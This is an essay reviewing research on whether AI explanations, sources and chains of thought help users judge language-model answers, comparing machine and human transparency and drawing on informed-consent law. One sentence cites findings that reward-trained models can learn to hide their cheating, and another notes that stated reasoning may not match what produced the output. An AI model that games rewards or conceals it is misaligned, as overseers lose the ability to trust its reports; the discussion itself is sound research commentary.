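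An explanation can also please readers without improving their judgement. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 people checked a model's solutions to mathematical word problems. Some saw an ordinary chain of thought, and others saw one rewritten into self-contained steps meant to be easy to verify. People found the rewritten version more useful and easier to use, but they were no better at judging the solutions and no more likely to correct them. The researchers suspect that the rewritten version's much greater length cancelled out the benefit. Length may also persuade people by itself, since *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier work in which wordiness and visual cues increased trust.

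### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no style questions each, along with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, half of which were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation of up to 180 words, with three source links, or with both. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, which probably explains why participants who saw only the answers accepted more wrong ones than right ones.

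| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Sources without explanations therefore helped, however harmful a wrong answer might be. Explanations without sources had a mixed effect but could still help overall. If an assistant were right 80% of the time and people reacted as they did here, explanations would do more good than harm unless accepting a wrong answer were nearly ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That estimate is rough because people already accepted 78.2%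 of the wrong answers without an explanation, which left little room for the figure to rise.

Explanations also made people less curious. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time when a wrong answer came alone, but 27.6% of the time when an explanation supported it. This matters because a follow-up question is one of the few ways a chat user can discover a mistake.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but did not open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the difference may not come entirely from the sources. The links were also unusually good, leading to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate. Users whose assistant cites poor pages or invents references could not expect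 the same benefit.

People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanations contradicted themselves. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed in other ways, but many participants described noticing the contradictions. A contradiction is perhaps the closest a written explanation comes to an error readers can see for themselves, but it only helps when the model happens to contradict itself.

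Asking the model further questions gave less protection. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people accepted it in 9 of them. The participants then tried the tasks again with suggested follow-ups such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, mostly without any change in the answer. People avoided a ChatGPT mistake in 11 cases, and in 7 of those they had checked its sources. The numbers are small, but they suggest that checking sources outside the conversation is a better test of an answer than asking the model more questions.

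More recent work on sources is less encouraging. *PaperTrail* (2026) presents an interface for questions about research papers that shows individual claims in an answer beside their evidence. The 26 participants trusted the language model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but they did not rely on it significantly less. The researchers note that several participants made few edits because they were short of time, which may have hidden an effect. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), citing sources increased trust more than other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions, and trust didn't always match the quality of the answers. Participants largely ignored sources on subjective questions, and the tenant deciding whether to accept a landlord's offer would need help with those too.

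### Visible reasoning and arguments on both sides

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared the kinds of explanation that today's assistants offer. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem themselves. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four of them right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

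| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw the full chain of thought accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and almost the same number of wrong ones. These results don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that chains of thought persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are right. The conclusion fits the one-sided arguments better, because they raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though by much less for the wrong ones.

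People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, but they accepted more right answers when they saw the full chain of thought. Both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly overall. For an assistant that is right 80% of the time, the two-sided arguments would be the better choice on these figures only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about four times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points between groups could easily be due to chance.

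People were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. In 83.0% of cases, participants said the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written those arguments afterwards. They said the same of the actual chain of thought in only 56.5% of cases. When they found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Confusing reasoning led to wrong answers more often, so people's confusion was a useful warning. Rewriting a chain of thought to read more smoothly could remove that warning.

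Earlier tests of arguing both sides had weaker results. Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations that highlighted evidence for the AI's second choice. In their pilot study, these explanations caused less overreliance than one-sided ones, but they helped less when the AI was right. In the main study, neither kind improved overall accuracy. They also tried showing the counterargument only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with those uncertain recommendations less often, but didn't make significantly more correct decisions. As in the work of Steyvers and colleagues, making people doubt an answer was easier than helping them find a better one.

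### Giving detail on request

If too much information can hide a mistake, an assistant could begin with a short answer and let users open the rest, which designers call progressive disclosure. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks to see them, but they did not test this. Their experiments indirectly support the proposal by showing a risk of displaying everything by default. The finding that long explanations raise users' confidence without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones also supports it.

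Muralidhar (2025), in *Operationalizing Transparency in AI Systems through Progressive Disclosure in User Interface Design*, built prototypes of this kind for the writing assistant Notion.ai and the medical assistant Docus.ai. Thirty people took part in the first study and 50 in the second, which included interviews with eight doctors and eight medical students. Their feedback supported giving explanations gradually in small pieces, and Muralidhar found that the order of the pieces mattered. The studies gathered opinions and did not measure whether people made better decisions. People also preferred the rewritten chains of thought that did not improve their accuracy, so the feedback is encouraging evidence that users are comfortable with gradual explanations, but it does not show that these explanations improve their judgement.

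The main danger of hiding an explanation is that users never open it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened a link only about a quarter of the time when they had one. If users opened hidden explanations equally rarely, they would miss a warning inside one about three times out of four. The people who most need the warning may be the least likely to look for it, because they have no reason to doubt the answer.

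An assistant should therefore show warnings first and keep longer reasoning behind a button. For the question about ibuprofen, the first screen might hold only the warning about bleeding, the advice to ask a pharmacist and a link to the relevant line of the leaflet. Someone who wants to know how the two drugs affect clotting could open a longer explanation. The message about the three-bathroom apartment similarly directed people to the one fact that mattered, but somebody had to know that the apartment was unusual. The researchers propose training a second model to detect such cases, and its mistakes would limit how much users could rely on the warnings.

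Another option is to ask people for their own answer before showing the model's. This may have helped in the third apartment experiment, but people who consult an assistant because they know nothing about a subject have little to write down. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that slowed people down, for example by making them wait before they saw an explanation. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer right ones, and they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction might therefore drop the designs that protect its customers best.

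### Why the results differ

Explanations seem to help most when they make mistakes easy to find. In the mazes, anyone could see that a path crossed a wall. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that participants could not check, so people had to judge by how convincing the explanation was. Sources fall in between because people can use them to check an answer, but only by opening and reading them. This may be why links reduced overreliance in one study while a more elaborate display of evidence had no clear effect in another. The second study was also much smaller, so it may have missed a modest improvement.

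Signs of uncertainty help only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones. In the study by Kim and colleagues, every contradictory explanation supported a wrong answer. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the simulated assistant's expressions of doubt were based on an internal measure related to accuracy. An assistant that added "I may be wrong" to every reply would not help users choose which replies to check.

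The experiments also contain far more mistakes than many people meet in daily use. Half of the answers were wrong in the studies by Kim and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues, and even the AI that judged reviews in the study by Bansal and colleagues was wrong 16% of the time. Someone whose assistant has been right fifty times in a row has less reason to open a link than a paid participant who has just seen several doubtful answers. They might therefore check less often, which would weaken the protection that sources offer. But they would also see fewer wrong answers, and an explanation that persuades people to accept right answers would do more good. Which effect matters more depends on how serious the remaining mistakes are.

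## The comparison with explaining human decisions

People rarely ask for a complete account of the mechanism when another person makes a decision. Nobody scans a judge's brain before accepting a sentence, and a pharmacist who advises against ibuprofen doesn't have to say which neurons were active at the time. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that many demands on machines are therefore too high. Their case, often called the double standard argument, goes roughly as follows:

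1. Human deciders are opaque. They can give reasons, but they cannot show the process that produced the decision.
2. Machines are, or can be made, at least as transparent as human deciders.
3. If people accept this level of transparency from human deciders, they should accept it from machines.
4. Therefore, demands that machines be more transparent than human deciders are mistaken.

The argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to explain behaviour. An explanation can refer to physical matter, to how the parts of a system work together, or to beliefs and desires. He called the third the intentional stance. If Mary stays at home on Saturday, a friend can explain that she overspent last week and is saving to buy a home. A description of her brain would be far longer and less useful. Zerilli and colleagues think judges and officials explain their decisions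 in much the same way, and that machines should offer something similar, such as a list of the factors they used and how much each one mattered.

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanation but criticize the demand to inspect a system's "innards". In 2018, a British House of Lords committee conceded that full technical transparency might be impossible for some AI systems. It still wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems in fields such as law, medicine and finance, even if those systems were less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues object that the judges, doctors and loan officers in those fields could not meet that standard themselves.

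### How well people know their own reasons

Psychologists have collected a good deal of evidence for the first premise. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which people misjudged what had influenced them. In one, by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write the essay moved towards the view it defended. When the researchers asked these people what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

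Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study took place in a shop. As *Stranger than Fiction* describes it, participants in a supposed consumer survey chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by four to one, according to *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Turpin and colleagues found a similar unacknowledged position effect in language models.

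Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people answer "why?" by consulting general beliefs about what causes such choices. These beliefs give the right answer only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Shoppers expect the quality of stockings to affect their choice, but not the position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the sceptical reading of the stocking study mistakes what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper could be right that they liked the feel of a pair without knowing that its position had made them like it.

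People can even give reasons for a choice they did not make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including switches that people said afterwards they had noticed raises the figure to at most 26%. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness.

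The reasons people gave for the switched faces were as detailed, confident and emotional as their reasons for real choices. Some people mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. But others described the face they had chosen, so people sometimes still gave at least part of their real reason. The choice was also trivial, and someone who sentences a defendant or rejects a loan application presumably pays closer attention.

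More recent evidence suggests that people have better self-knowledge than earlier work indicated. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people. In some tasks, people made 100 choices between rental homes that differed in nine respects, including size, kitchen quality and traffic, then reported how much weight they had given to each. The average correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from their choices was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, and 0.57 when people chose between films.

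Many participants had considered only one feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations remained high without them, at 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests that participants weren't just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. They were less accurate about how they had combined the features into a decision.

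These results fit Nisbett and Wilson's explanation better than they may seem to, because Morris and colleagues listed the relevant features on the screen, which made the causes both noticeable and plausible. A loan officer may likewise report quite accurately how much income mattered compared with savings, but miss the effect of an applicant's smart clothes. The first premise is therefore true of influences that people overlook or would not expect, and much less true of factors they consciously weigh. This is still a serious limitation, because hidden influences matter most for discrimination.

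### Why people seem easier to understand

Human decision-makers are partly opaque too, but they cause less concern than machines. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) suspected that this is because people overestimate how well they understand each other. For *The Human Black-Box*, they ran three online experiments with about 400 people each. Some participants considered how a judge assesses the risk that a defendant will reoffend, how a recruiter evaluates video interviews, or how a radiologist diagnoses a disease from scans. Others considered an algorithm doing the same job. Half rated their understanding from 1 to 7 straight away, and the other half did so after explaining the process in detail.

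| Who decides | Rated straight away | Rated after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm evaluating interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain the decision process lowered people's ratings of how well they understood it in every case, but the drop was at least about twice as large for human decision-makers as for algorithms. For judges, the gap between human and algorithm shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19. For recruiters, it was still 0.80 afterward, so people still felt they understood recruiters better than the algorithm.

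Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to projection, in which people assume that others decide as they would. In a further experiment, telling people that the risk of reoffending was easy to assess increased their illusion of understanding the judge, but not their illusion of understanding the algorithm. In another, the illusion about radiologists shrank when people first described how they differed from a radiologist.

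The ratings measure how well people feel they understand a decision, so they can't show that judges and algorithms are equally opaque. Projection may also be partly justified, since people resemble each other. Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that holding opaque but more accurate algorithms to higher standards than the people they replace may harm society. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, replies that "yet more accurate" is an important qualification that needs evidence in each field.

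The algorithms in these experiments did not produce language. A language model that outputs "I weighed the risks" sounds much more like a person than a risk score does, so users may project their own thinking onto it too. They would then overestimate their understanding of the assistant as much as they do their understanding of the judge, even though the assistant is less like them.

### Whether machines are at least as transparent

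Zerilli and colleagues support the second premise with four kinds of explanation that Binns and colleagues described in 2018. If a model sets the price of car insurance, the insurer can tell a driver which factors raised or lowered the price, what share of similar drivers got the cheapest rate, what happened with a comparable customer, or what would have changed the result. For example, the insurer could say that the driver would have qualified for the cheapest rate by doing no more than 10% of their driving at night. Few human underwriters could be so exact, so the premise is plausible for models with a short list of meaningful inputs.

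The comparison is less secure for a language model that reads free text. The model can state its reasons in fluent sentences, as a person can, but *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) notes that such explanations often do not match the procedure that produced the output, and tests with planted hints support this. Both people and models can therefore give sincere-sounding reasons that leave out the real cause.

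### When an explanation has to include the design

*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) argues that machines should meet a higher standard in two kinds of case. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people, illustrates one of them. An explanation in terms of beliefs would say that the plane's stabilising software "believed" the nose was rising and "decided" to push it down. This leaves out what the engineers needed to know: the design relied heavily on a single sensor, and that sensor had failed.

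Human behaviour sometimes needs the same kind of explanation. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, the disorder explains the swearing better than any intention does. But Günther and Kasirzadeh point out that investigators can usually examine and change software more easily than a brain, and that people are responsible for the software they design. They conclude that machines should by default meet a higher standard of explanation than people, though an exception could be made if that standard kept a valuable system out of use.

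Zerilli and colleagues could reply that crash investigators and passengers need different explanations. Their argument mainly concerns the reasons officials give to the people they make decisions about, and a crash investigator is not looking for a justification of that kind. This reply is fair for passengers, but by making it they would give up the broader claim that the same standard of transparency should apply to people and machines.

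The crash is also an imperfect analogy for a chatbot's mistakes. Engineers chose to rely on one sensor and could find that choice in their plans, whereas nobody designed a language model's answer about ibuprofen. Still, developers can test a model in ways that nobody can test a judge. They can repeat a question a thousand times with one detail changed, or suppress a feature and see whether the answer changes. A judge who heard the same case twice would remember the first hearing. Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no one had argued that machines have more potential for transparency than people. These experiments are a good reason to think that machines do, and a deployer has little excuse for skipping a useful test that is easy to run.

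The other case is what Günther and Kasirzadeh call a proper black box. They imagine an image-recognition network with 1,200 inputs, each representing the colour of a pixel. One of the features it uses to detect dogs might be

x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ ÷ x₂³

where each x is the value of one pixel. No belief, such as "dogs have four legs", corresponds to this formula. Dennett allowed talk of a system's beliefs only where it helps to predict what the system will do, so here there may be no reasons to report. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that people would have to rely on an explanation of the design.

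That doesn't follow for everyone who wants an explanation, because an ordinary user would learn nothing from the formula. A bank should not use such a model to refuse loans. The same standard applies to people, since a loan officer who could give no grounds for a refusal would also be unacceptable. Language models fall in between. Some of their features correspond to recognisable concepts, but much of the remaining computation may be as hard to put into words as the pixel formula.

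### Reasons as commitments

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts that people often invent reasons for their decisions afterwards, but argues that stating a reason can make it true of later decisions. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant because of their handshake, but sincerely says the problem was a lack of experience. If the recruiter then hires someone with equally little experience, colleagues will complain of inconsistency. To avoid this, the recruiter will tend to give experience more weight, so the stated reason becomes a better guide to their later decisions.

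Later experiments on choice blindness support this. When people saw the same faces again, those the researchers had tricked tended to pick the face they had defended over the one they had first preferred. In a 2018 study by Strandberg and colleagues, participants rated a political statement, and the researchers then made it look as if the participants had taken the opposite view. Many did not notice and defended that view. The resulting change in attitude was still there a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for the new view.

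Peters contrasts this with a program that explains another model's predictions of reoffending. The program might name age as the deciding factor when the model used ethnicity. Since the program doesn't influence the model, its explanation will stay wrong until a programmer discovers the error.

This kind of commitment does not help the first applicant, who lost the job over a handshake and got a false explanation. It is hardly reassuring that people become loyal to choices they never made, even if this makes them more predictable. Complaints about inconsistency are rare, and Peters also infers from this that people mostly live up to their stated reasons. But a rejected applicant seldom sees the other applications, so much inconsistency could go unnoticed. The evidence is still good enough for Peters's modest claim that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of machines.

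Language models complicate the contrast because the same model gives the answer and the explanation. Its stated reason becomes part of the text from which it computes its next answers. An assistant that has just warned against ibuprofen because it can cause bleeding may therefore apply the same reasoning when the user asks about aspirin. But the effect normally ends with the conversation, unless the app stores the reason, and it doesn't reach other users. The company deploying the assistant can partly make up for this by publishing the rules the assistant should follow and testing each new version against them. The commitment then comes from the company, which can be criticised for breaking it.

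Until companies do this, explanations that sound human carry a risk that Peters describes. People have learned to expect that someone who gives a reason will act on it later, and they may extend the same trust to a machine that has made no such commitment.

### Unfamiliar mistakes

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, disputes that equal transparency would justify holding humans and AI systems to equal standards. Hill argues that human opacity is tolerable because the hidden processes are much the same in everyone, change slowly and are relatively safe, whereas AI systems differ from one another, change quickly and may go wrong in ways no person would. Hill refers to the fear, shared by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, that a powerful AI could destroy humanity by following its instructions in some strange way, such as turning the universe into paper clips.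 A more ordinary worry is that AI will discriminate in new ways that people do not know how to look for.

The x-ray network that relied on the word "portable" is a mild example. A radiologist may make mistakes because of tiredness or prejudice, but is unlikely to diagnose a disease from a label describing the machine. A hospital that checked only for familiar human mistakes would not have caught the network's mistake.

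Zerilli and colleagues think human prejudice is harder to remove than machine bias because it is tied to emotion, while most machine bias comes from faulty data that developers could in principle correct. Regular software updates could serve the same purpose as continuing education for doctors. Hill considers this a strong answer to the worry that machines will copy human prejudice, but not to the worry that they will develop new forms of it.

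Unacknowledged prejudice has done too much harm for human opacity to be called safe. But Hill's argument requires only that it be safer than AI opacity, and the unfamiliar mistakes machines make do justify extra scrutiny. These mistakes don't show that each user needs a longer explanation, since testers and auditors should be the ones to find them. Hill also denies that the higher standard for AI is a double standard, because it would apply equally to a new kind of human whose hidden processes were as varied and unpredictable as AI's.

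### Sanctions, scale and privacy

A person who decides badly can face questioning, dismissal or prison. Zerilli and colleagues do not think this justifies a higher standard for machines. They argue that sanctions exist because people have selfish motives, and that machines do not need such incentives because nothing can tempt them to behave badly. That was a reasonable view of risk scores in 2018. It is harder to defend for language models that developers train with rewards, because a model can learn from the rewards to hide its cheating, as Baker and colleagues found. A fine cannot deter a model, so any sanction has to fall on the developer or deployer.

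Users can question a language model as they would a person, and for as long as they like. But the model has no reputation or job to lose if it defends a wrong answer, and follow-up questions seldom led to a correction in the study by Kim and colleagues.

Officials also often decide in committees, whose members can question one another. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this guarantees good reasons. They cite a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues in which people tried to jump the queue for a photocopier. Others were more likely to let them in if they added "because I have to make copies", which was true of everyone in the queue. The study concerned strangers and a small favour, so it is weak evidence about how a parole board decides. But it suggests why a user might accept an assistant's answer simply because it comes with a reason.

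Scale is a more important difference. Suppose an assistant answers two million questions about drug interactions a year and gets 1% of them wrong, while a pharmacist answers 5,000 and gets 2% wrong. The assistant is the better adviser for any one person, but it gives 20,000 wrong answers a year and the pharmacist gives 100. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people's decisions also affect millions, as those of a supreme court do, and that transparency should depend on what is at stake rather than on who decides. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend a certification scheme and regular monitoring, which can include independent reviews and annual reports. By that principle, the company behind a widely used assistant should disclose a great deal about how it performs on medical questions, but not about how it performs on low-stakes requests such as writing limericks.

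Their reply does not address the fact that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. If two pharmacists err independently on 2% of questions, both will be wrong on 0.04%, or one question in 2,500. If the assistant errs systematically on 1% of questions, asking it again leaves the risk at 1%. Asking the assistant and then one pharmacist would reduce it to 0.02%, provided their mistakes are unrelated. A supreme court's errors also affect many people, but the court publishes its reasoning and lawyers can criticise it. An assistant may repeat a mistaken answer in thousands of private chats before anyone notices the pattern, so users depend on the company to look for it.

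Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention privacy as a difference but do not develop the point. People have a right to keep many of their thoughts to themselves, which limits how far an employer or a court may probe them. A model has no such right, so an auditor can inspect its activations without wronging it. Users still have a right to privacy over the medical and financial details in conversation logs, and companies have a right to protect their trade secrets. These rights may justify restricting who sees the records, but they are a poor reason to keep no records or to refuse access to a trusted auditor.

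### What follows for explanations of language models

The comparison is a good argument against requiring complete knowledge of a model's mechanism before using it. Judges, doctors and pharmacists could not meet that requirement, and society relies on them anyway. But it does so partly because of their training, their records and the chance to appeal, so a model's deployer has to offer some equivalent. Herrera reaches a similar view about language models and recommends, rather than total transparency, decisions that people can contest and audit.

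The comparison does not excuse a refusal to explain. The House of Lords committee also said that no AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life should be in use unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. If that means a complete account of the computation, no official could meet the same standard. If it means the actual grounds for the decision, people already expect that from a court or a public authority, and they have no reason to expect less when a machine is involved. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) holds that the people who use AI systems should be able to explain the decisions they base on them.

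Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, go further and argue that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend less on transparency than on understanding why the decision is correct. Relying on justification suits a user who can check the reasons, like the person asking about ibuprofen. It is riskier for someone who has been refused something, because an organisation can often find a respectable justification for a decision it made on other grounds. Zerilli and colleagues observe that judges sometimes settle on an outcome before searching for a precedent to support it. Unlike a good justification, a faithful explanation protects people against this. The deployer of a model can also test whether the stated grounds made a difference by rerunning the case, which isn't possible with a judge.

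## How medicine and law decide how much must be disclosed

Doctors regularly explain treatments that their patients cannot fully understand, and that the doctors themselves sometimes don't either. Courts have therefore had to decide how much doctors must tell patients before asking for their consent. Their answers are a useful comparison for language models. European courts and lawmakers have recently faced a similar question about automated decisions.

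### The elements of informed consent

Medical ethics textbooks usually divide informed consent into five elements. The doctor must disclose the relevant information, and the patient must understand it, be competent to decide, choose voluntarily, and authorise the treatment. A patient who signs a form without reading it has authorised an operation without understanding it. A patient may also understand the operation fully but sign because a relative threatened them, in which case the choice is not voluntary.

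American courts required doctors to get a patient's consent long before they required them to explain much. In Mohr v. Williams (1905), a patient had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon decided that the other ear was worse and operated on that one. The court held that he needed her consent to operate on the left ear. The phrase "informed consent" entered American case law in 1957, when a California appeal court used it in Salgo v. Leland Stanford, a case about a man paralysed after a diagnostic procedure.

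*Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI* (Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2024) recounts that courts at first paid more attention to what the doctor had disclosed than to what the patient had understood. Critics objected that this left patients to make sense of the information alone. By the 1980s the aim had become shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient discuss the choice together. The American Medical Association now advises doctors to assess how much a patient can absorb and adapt what they say to suit.

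### Three measures of enough

Courts have used three measures of how much a doctor must disclose. The oldest is professional custom. In Natanson v. Kline (1960), the Supreme Court of Kansas limited the duty to what a reasonable doctor would disclose in similar circumstances. Doctors can follow this rule easily because they know what their colleagues tell patients. But if the whole profession keeps quiet about a risk, a patient who wasn't told about it has no legal claim under this rule.

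In Canterbury v. Spence (1972), the federal appeal court in Washington based a doctor's duty to disclose on what a reasonable patient would need to know, rather than on medical custom. Jerry Canterbury was 19 when a surgeon operated on his back without telling him about the risk of paralysis, which the surgeon later put at about 1%. The day after the operation he fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding about the treatment. Both the likelihood and the severity of the harm count, so a very small chance of death may be material when a larger chance of a bruise is not. The court made exceptions for emergencies and for cases where the disclosure itself would seriously harm the patient.

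A patient may care about a risk that a reasonable patient would not. In the Australian case Rogers v. Whitaker (1992), a woman who was almost blind in one eye questioned a surgeon at length about the possible complications of operating on it, but never asked whether the operation could damage her good eye. The risk was about 1 in 14,000, and the surgeon did not mention it. She lost the sight in her good eye. The High Court held that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would find it significant.

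The UK Supreme Court adopted both patient-centred measures in Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had told her obstetrician she was worried about her baby's size. Diabetic mothers have a 9 to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders will become stuck during birth. The obstetrician did not mention this risk, because serious harm to the baby was rare and she thought most women who heard of the risk would choose a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did become stuck, and the baby was deprived of oxygen and developed cerebral palsy. The court held that the obstetrician should have disclosed the risk and discussed a caesarean. It also rejected the idea that patients must ask the right question first, since someone who has never heard of a danger can't ask about it.

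Doctors' judgement still matters under this rule. In McCulloch v. Forth Valley Health Board (2023), a cardiologist had not offered anti-inflammatory drugs, such as ibuprofen, to a man who later died of a heart condition. The UK Supreme Court held that professional standards determine which alternative treatments are reasonable, and that the doctor must then tell the patient about those.

When the person on a blood thinner asks about ibuprofen, all three measures would probably require a warning about bleeding. They differ on less obvious details. Suppose the person is having a tooth removed on Friday. Extra bleeding would then matter especially to them, but an assistant told only about the headache would have no reason to mention dental work. A doctor might learn of the appointment by asking, and so could an assistant.

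### Why none of the measures requires the mechanism

Under each of these measures, a doctor can obtain valid consent without explaining the full mechanism of a treatment. The court in Canterbury said that doctors need not give patients "a short medical education", but it expected them to cover the dangers of the treatment, the alternatives, and what would probably happen without treatment. The judges in Montgomery warned against bombarding patients with technical information they could not be expected to grasp. Doctors could not meet a duty to explain the full mechanism of drugs like lithium, because nobody fully knows how they work.

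A detail about how a treatment works or is made can still be material. The blood thinner heparin usually comes from pigs, which matters to some patients for religious reasons. If a treatment is experimental and nobody knows why it seems to work, the patient may reasonably want to know that too. In each case the patient needs only the one relevant fact, not the rest of the pharmacology.

Doctors can use the same reasoning to decide when to mention that a model was involved. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, review the use of AI in surgical consent. They think a hospital need not tell each patient that software corrected the grammar of an approved leaflet. It should tell patients if a model estimated their personal risk or ranked their treatment options. They suggest asking whether the output reaches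 the patient, whether it changes the recommendation, whether it introduces an uncertain risk, and whether a reasonable patient would care.

Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, describes a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of being cancer and highlights the parts of the scan it relied on. When the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, the radiologist realises that she can't say. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends and for which decision, what its confidence means in practice, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. The court in Canterbury expected similar disclosure from a surgeon. If the software had performed poorly on scans of people with scarred lungs, a patient with scarred lungs would need to know that far more than which pixels it had weighted.

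### Five lessons for explaining AI

Menon and colleagues, a team that includes doctors, sociologists and computer scientists, draw five lessons from informed consent:

1. Explaining a decision to people respects their dignity and their ability to deliberate, even if their options are limited.
2. Explanations can be selective and suit a particular audience.
3. Professional norms have to support the written rules.
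4. The idea of a good explanation will change, so rules need regular revision.
5. Explanations of one system affect how people see AI in general.

The second lesson has the best support, as it fits the experiments in which people who saw a model's whole formula overlooked an obvious mistake. Menon and colleagues conclude that policymakers should judge an explanation by its stated purpose. They also conclude that it would be better to require disclosure of risks and ways to reduce them than disclosure of a particular model's details.

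Medical trainees learn the norms for talking to patients from senior doctors who watch and correct them, and a doctor who treats patients dismissively may lose the respect of colleagues. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that computer scientists have no equivalent system, so someone would have to create one. Rules alone don't ensure good explanations. Menon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nahar and colleagues, who designed policies for explanations and AI models together and found it easy to write poor explanations that followed a policy's wording but defeated its purpose. They therefore suggest asking companies for evidence that users understand their explanations, although medicine itself mostly checks patients' understanding informally.

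Their advice to offer explanations routinely is harder to assess. They point out that people are most interested after bad news. A patient whose mammogram shows a possible tumour asks about false positives, while one with a clear result may ask nothing. If people receive explanations only after a failure, they have no earlier experience to draw on, and their trust may suffer. But in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, routine explanations made people accept more wrong answers and ask fewer questions. Routinely arguing for a system's answers might therefore do harm, though it could still be worthwhile to disclose the system's limits routinely.

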